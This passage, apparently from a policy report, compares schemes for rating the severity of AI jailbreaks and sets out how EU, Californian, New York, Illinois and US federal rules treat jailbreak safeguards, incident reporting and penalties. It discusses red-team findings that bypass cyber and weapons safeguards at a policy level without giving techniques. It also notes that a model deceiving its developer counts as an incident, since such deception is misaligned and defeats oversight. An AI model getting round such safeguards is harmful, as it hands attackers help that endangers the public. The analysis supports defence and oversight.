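| Capability gain | 0 | 2 | The point in dispute |
| Capability scope | 1 | 1 | Works on many programs, but for one kind of task |
| Ease of deployment | 2 | 2 | Ordinary requests, then manual steps that a competent programmer could do |
| Ease of discovery | 2 | 2 | Amazon found it within days of the release |
| Total | 5, but the zero overrides it | 7 out of 12 | |

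Three of the four scores are the same in both columns, so a shared scale would have narrowed the dispute in June without settling it. The remaining question would have been whether the technique also works on harder flaws, which testers could have checked.

Anthropic says its own scale would rate the finding CJS-0. Yet the company trained a new classifier to block the technique, and accepted more false positives in routine debugging, to get its model back on the market. Government pressure therefore influenced the response more than Anthropic's view of the jailbreak's severity did.

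### When the baseline moves

Both schemes measure capability gain against the tools available at the time, so a rating can fall even when neither the model nor the jailbreak has changed. Suppose a jailbroken model completes 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and the best tool that anyone can use without a jailbreak completes 20 per cent. The gain is 40 percentage points. If a rival releases an equally capable model with hardly any safeguards a year later, the gain falls to zero, even though attackers now have a much better tool than before.

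A fixed baseline would have the opposite problem. If assessors kept comparing models with the tools of early December 2021, a jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell would always count as severe, and developers would spend time closing it instead of more dangerous ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that an advanced cyber capability may later become common defensive practice.

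Supporters of a moving baseline can also argue that a severity scale is for deciding what to fix first, and that a jailbreak is less urgent if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic until the site fails. Attackers can already buy this service on the black market or use a model with fewer safeguards, so the jailbreak adds little unless it improves the attack.

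This argument is good for Log4Shell but weaker for a rival's model. The Log4Shell rating fell because defenders learned of the flaw and could detect it, which made the world safer. In the rival example, the rating fell because attackers gained another source of help. Both changes lower the rating in the same way, so falling ratings could mean either that jailbreaks are becoming less dangerous or that dangerous help is becoming easier to get.

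Assessors could separate the two by publishing a second score, measured against the tools available on a fixed date. The first score would help a company decide what to repair now, and the second would show governments how much help attackers can get from AI in total. OpenAI already uses a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, for its thresholds on biological and chemical weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question that might benefit from an industry-wide approach.

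A company would also have to re-rate unfixed jailbreaks periodically, because their scores can rise as well as fall. A jailbreak's gain may be zero because a rival's weakly guarded model gives the same help, but the gain returns if the rival fixes that model. If someone publishes a secret technique, its discoverability score goes from lowest to highest in a day.

### Who gives the scores

The company whose model failed will usually do the scoring, since it receives the report and can run the model with and without safeguards. The newsletter Resilient Cyber says people will doubt a scale owned by the developers, just as they doubt software vendors that rate their own flaws. Its author would prefer an independent body, and suggests merging the work with AIVSS, a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities from the security organisation OWASP. The author is a founding member of AIVSS, as are representatives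 of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

Anthropic's rule that assessors may only raise a level limits the company's discretion less than it seems to, because a company that wants a low rating can still give low scores on the axes. The choice between 0 and 1 for capability gain matters most, since a 0 overrides everything else. That choice depends on which other tools the company tests and how hard it tries to get the same result from them. The company may find that a public tool does as well as the jailbroken model if it spends an afternoon adapting the tool to the task, or that the jailbreak does more if it spends that afternoon trying harder targets.

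A public rubric is already an improvement on the companies' bounty programmes, whose grading standards are secret. An outsider who disagrees with a published rating can say which score is wrong and test it, but only if the company publishes the four scores and the evidence for them, and the outsider knows the technique. A trusted third party would have to check the scores for jailbreaks that are too dangerous to describe publicly.

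The government could be that third party. While Fable 5 was still offline, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) recommended that the US government create a central process to receive jailbreak reports, assess their severity and respond accordingly. It also recommended that CAISI and the National Security Agency meet developers monthly to track whether attackers or defenders were ahead. Officials with such a process might still have overreacted in June, but they would have had to rate the severity of Amazon's finding before deciding how to respond.

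### What the ratings leave out

The ratings describe a technique, but the damage also depends on where the model is running. Resilient Cyber compares a customer service chatbot with an agent that can change a company's live systems by itself, where the same jailbreak is much more dangerous. According to Kumari, Microsoft similarly says that people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, and not by the jailbreak technique alone.

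A developer can't know every system its customers have connected to a model, so it may be reasonable for the developer to rate the technique and for each customer to assess its own exposure. CVSS divides the work in a similar way, but in Resilient Cyber's experience, most organisations never assess their own exposure.

Neither scheme scores whether criminals are already using the jailbreak. The two likelihood scores estimate how easily criminals could use it, which is useful when a finding is new. Once a company has evidence of attacks, that evidence should outweigh the estimate. Software security measures likelihood separately, with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw within 30 days. A similar forecast for jailbreaks would need records of real attacks, which few people outside the companies have. Some records must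 exist, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks.

The largest omission is biology. Most of the promises in the companies' frameworks concern biological and chemical weapons at least as much as hacking, but neither scheme covers jailbreaks that unlock help with a pathogen. The developers have reasons to start with hacking. The Fable 5 dispute concerned hacking, and testers can measure capability gain there by giving several models the same code and seeing which ones find the flaw. They can't safely run an equivalent test for a biological weapon. A detailed public rubric for biology might also reveal which steps of making a weapon are hardest.

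*JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes how 0DIN, an AI security group, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10 by how much prohibited content the model produces in areas that include chemical and biological threats. The amount of prohibited content is easier to measure than uplift, but, as in Anthropic's bounties, it shows only indirectly how much an attacker would gain.

The cyber scales would need changes before they could be used for biology. Anthropic gives a technique zero for breadth if it works on only a single vulnerability, which makes sense when defenders can patch that vulnerability. In biology, a skilled group may need help with only one step to make a weapon, so a jailbreak that helps with just that step could be extremely serious.

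### What a rating obliges a company to do

Anthropic's explanation of the scale sets no required response or deadline for any level from CJS-0 to CJS-4. A company could therefore rate a jailbreak as critical and take a month to fix it without violating the scheme. The Forum offers its ratings for prioritizing fixes, and neither Tom's Hardware nor Kumari reports a deadline for any rating. For a score of zero, the Forum advises relying on ordinary measures.

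Anthropic's one relevant promise outside the scale is to begin preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. The promise sets no deadline for confirming the severity or for completing the work.

There are good reasons not to set deadlines yet. The schemes are drafts, and nobody has shown that two assessors would give the same jailbreak the same rating. With deadlines in place, a wrong rating could force a model offline unnecessarily. The American experience with CVSS also suggests that a deadline based on severity alone can direct effort to the wrong flaws.

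One reason Anthropic may raise a jailbreak's rating is that the company can't fix it soon. If higher ratings meant shorter deadlines, the jailbreaks that take longest to repair would have the least time. A workable rule would have to set separate deadlines for containment and repair. A company might have a day to contain a critical jailbreak, for example by blocking the affected kind of request or limiting it to vetted users, and several weeks to retrain its classifiers.

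Any such rule would give companies a stronger reason to score their own jailbreaks low. At present, a company that rates a jailbreak CJS-2 instead of CJS-4 gains little except better publicity. If CJS-4 meant restricting a profitable model within a day, the lower rating could save the company millions of dollars. Few outsiders would then accept a rating that only the company had checked.

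## When promises become legal duties

Neither severity scale sets a deadline for fixing a jailbreak, but some jurisdictions now impose legal duties on companies regarding their safeguards. In the European Union, companies that sign an official code promise safeguards that withstand jailbreaks, and a regulator can check whether the safeguards do. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. The US federal government relies mostly on voluntary arrangements.

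### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which include help with CBRN weapons and large-scale cyberattacks. The details are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A company that doesn't sign it must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

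Signatories promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how they release the model. A company that publishes a model's weights therefore has to consider attackers who retrain the model as well as those who jailbreak it with prompts.

The Code doesn't define "sufficiently". It is more exact about the theft of model weights, for which a company must plan for attackers that include groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It sets no such standard attacker for jailbreaks. A company's tests have to match the skills of the attackers in its own risk scenarios, so a company whose scenarios include only amateurs can run weaker tests than one whose scenarios include a funded team.

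The more a company relies on its safeguards to justify a release, the more thoroughly it must test them. It must use at least state-of-the-art methods, so trying only last year's public jailbreaks would hardly be enough. It must also consider how far people have already bypassed the safeguards and how likely the safeguards are to weaken. Qualified outsiders must also run tests, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the company searched early and found nobody suitable. Samwald and colleagues give 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most tests.

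The company reports all this in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, normally by the time it releases the model. The company must explain why the risks are acceptable and what would make that justification fail. It must also explain how its safeguards meet the robustness requirement, describe their limitations, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A signatory in OpenAI's position in July 2026, when AISI had broken GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards in every round of testing, would have to explain to the AI Office why it considered the remaining risk acceptable. The public gets only a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

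After the release, signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, or delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. These terms are much more generous to evaluators than the agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology bounties. But signatories set the criteria for choosing the evaluators, and they can insist on a longer delay if publication would materially increase the risk, which would often be true of a working biology jailbreak.

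Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Article 101 of the Act also allows it to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code's wording is hardly more precise than that of the companies' frameworks, but a regulator can now act when it disagrees with a company about whether its safeguards are sufficient.

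### How a company's framework becomes binding

In September 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, having vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, that would have mandated extensive testing before and after a model's launch. SB 53 has no fixed testing regime, as the law firm Fisher Phillips explains in *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Developers must instead publish frameworks that describe how they assess and mitigate risks.

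California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and most provisions of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The main duties in all three laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the laws are very similar, and each requires these developers to "implement, comply with, and publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

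The words "comply with" turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. Suppose a company writes in its framework that expert red-teamers will attack every new classifier for at least 200 hours before release. If it releases one after only 120 hours of attacks, it breaks California law, even if the classifier is excellent and nobody is harmed. The state's attorney general can then seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 53*. If the company had promised only to test its classifiers "appropriately", the attorney general would have to show that 120 hours was inappropriate, which would be much harder.

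Companies therefore have a reason to write vague promises, since precise ones are easier to break. They can also change their promises. When SB 53 took effect, xAI's framework still had its one-in-twenty limit on answers to restricted questions. If xAI was large enough to fall under the law, it could have faced a penalty for releasing a model above that limit, unless it relied on the exception it had left itself. After xAI dropped the limit in June, releasing a model with the same test result would no longer have broken a promise.

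California's SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the company doesn't need anyone's approval. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and about how the company follows its framework, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company could violate this prohibition by calling its safeguards robust when its own tests showed they weren't.

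New York may eventually limit this freedom. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that a new state office will have the power to make rules under the act. But the act is now milder than the version the legislature first passed. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an amendment signed in March 2026 cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

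The European Code restricts revisions more. A signatory can rewrite its framework, but the new version must still be at least state of the art, and the signatory must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It must also reassess the framework at least once a year, or sooner if its safeguards have become materially less effective.

A company that operates in both the EU and California may prefer to write a single framework. METR (2025) published a template for one that marks which parts come from the Code. If a company copied the Code's promise of robustness into the framework it publishes in California, it would presumably have to keep that promise under Californian law too, even though the legislature has written no standard for jailbreaks.

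### What an auditor could check

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. Large developers must hire an independent third party every year to check whether they comply with the law, and California and New York have no such requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law firm says the audits start on 1 January 2028. Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, gave the date as 1 January 2027, but Wilson Sonsini (2026) also says the audit rules take effect later than most of the law.

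Companies must keep the full audit reports while they deploy the model and for five years afterwards. They must also publish redacted versions and send copies to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), describes this as a move from transparency to verification.

An auditor could verify a lot about a jailbreak defence without deciding how much safety is enough. Dated records would show whether the company ran the promised tests before the release, and whether the people who approved the release had seen the results. The auditor could compare published attack success rates with the raw data. The auditor could also send known jailbreaks through every route to the model, including cloud partners' services, to confirm that the classifiers were running everywhere the company said they were.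 The company's records would show how many days it took to fix each reported jailbreak.

Such an audit would reveal more when the promise is specific. An auditor could test Anthropic's promise to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first version. OpenAI promises only to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so an auditor could confirm little more than that the company wrote a Safeguards Report and set its thresholds before seeing the test results.

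The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Publishing the redacted reports should help, because other specialists can see which tests an auditor ran and object if they were too easy.

### The voluntary federal arrangements

The US government has mostly asked companies to cooperate. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, required agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified set of tests.

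Those tests measure a model's cyber capabilities, not how well its safeguards resist jailbreaks, and the order sets no standard for safeguards. It states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval. It also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but it does not threaten punishment for companies whose safeguards fail.

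The White House said in a social media post that it was not overseeing AI models and called such oversight "government overreach", according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. Ten days after the executive order, the government used export controls to restrict Claude Fable 5. Companies now know that the government is willing to use compulsory powers against a model it considers dangerous, even though joining the framework may be voluntary.

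Outsiders had little chance to judge the voluntary framework. On 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) sent a coalition letter asking Trump to publish the framework and develop it openly.

CAISI's pre-release testing also depends on voluntary agreements with the major developers. The testing covers more kinds of misuse than the June order, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). CAISI can test jailbreak defences, as it did with Fable 5, but its agreements don't give it the power to stop a release.

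On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is also voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company agrees to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, and to have an internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator check its controls. A board committee receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

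None of these four commitments mentions jailbreaks. The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A classifier can operate as intended and still miss a jailbreak its designers did not anticipate. The accord sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. If those standards included a shared set of attacks, the audits would be much easier to compare.

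The signatories accept that turning these steps into law may later make sense. Congress could also weaken the existing duties. A bipartisan draft from June 2026 would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Its effect on jailbreak defences would depend on which state laws it covered and what it replaced them with.

### One jailbreak under each set of rules

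Suppose it is March 2028, when all three state laws should be fully in force. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue states in its framework that its safeguards are "robust to jailbreaks". An outside tester finds a universal jailbreak that gets detailed help with chemical weapons and reports it to the company. There is no sign that anyone has misused it.

In the EU, the company has no fixed deadline for reporting the jailbreak, because nobody has been harmed. The jailbreak could count as a "near miss", meaning a serious incident could have happened but didn't. If the finding materially undermines a signatory's case that the risks are acceptable, the signatory must update its Model Report within a reasonable time, then send the update to the AI Office within five business days. If it concludes that the risks are no longer acceptable, it must strengthen the safeguards and, if necessary,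 restrict or withdraw the model.

The company probably has nothing to report in California, because SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" mainly by harm that has already happened, and the only category that doesn't require harm covers models that deceive their developer. New York's original act also covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, so a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons might well have qualified. The amended act is closer to California's law, and Illinois largely followed the other two states, so the company probably doesn't have to report in New York or Illinois either.

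The word "robust" could still cause the company legal trouble. If its tests supported the claim when it published the framework, it could argue that it had acted in good faith. That argument weakens the longer the company leaves the sentence unchanged after the tester's report. Blocking the jailbreak quickly would help, but so would replacing "robust" with a vaguer word, and the state laws allow either. A specific promise, such as to contain any universal jailbreak within three days, would give the attorney general a much clearer case if the company took three weeks.

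If an attacker found the same jailbreak before the company closed it, and used the model's help in an attack that killed 60 people, all four jurisdictions would require a report, because the attack would also exceed California's threshold for a catastrophe. That threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed five people would have to be reported in the EU but perhaps not in California.

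| Rules | Jailbreak with no known misuse | Attack that kills 60 people | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Updated Model Report to the AI Office, if the finding undermines the case for release | AI Office, within 10 days of learning that the model was involved | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Probably no report | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days, with a 24-hour deadline if more harm is imminent | $1 million per violation |
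| New York, RAISE Act | Probably no report | The state, within 72 hours of determining that an incident occurred | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Probably no report, but the annual audit could cover it | The state, within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| June order and CAISI agreements | No legal duty | No legal duty | None |
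| September accord | The company's own team fixes it, and the board committee may receive a report | The same | None |

The deadlines for New York and Illinois come from the New York Law Journal (2025) and *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* (2026). The EU also requires updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must analyse the causes, including how the attacker got around the safeguards. The public might learn little from California's incident reports, since the state exempts them from its public records law, according to the California Legislature.

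The penalties are for breaking the rules, so a company that had followed its framework and reported on time might pay nothing after an attack. For this company, 3 per cent of turnover is $600 million, while California's maximum for one violation is about $1 million. A penalty that small would hardly affect whether the company delayed a profitable model, though it might care more about the publicity of a lawsuit.

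The states' rules also require reports late for this kind of risk. If the first reportable event is a chemical attack, officials have missed the chance to warn other developers or check whether the repair worked. Requiring a report of every jailbreak would overwhelm officials with trivial ones. A legislature could instead require companies to report, within a few days, any jailbreak above a certain severity. It would first need a severity scale that covers chemical and biological weapons, which the two current scales don't, and someone outside the company to check the ratings.
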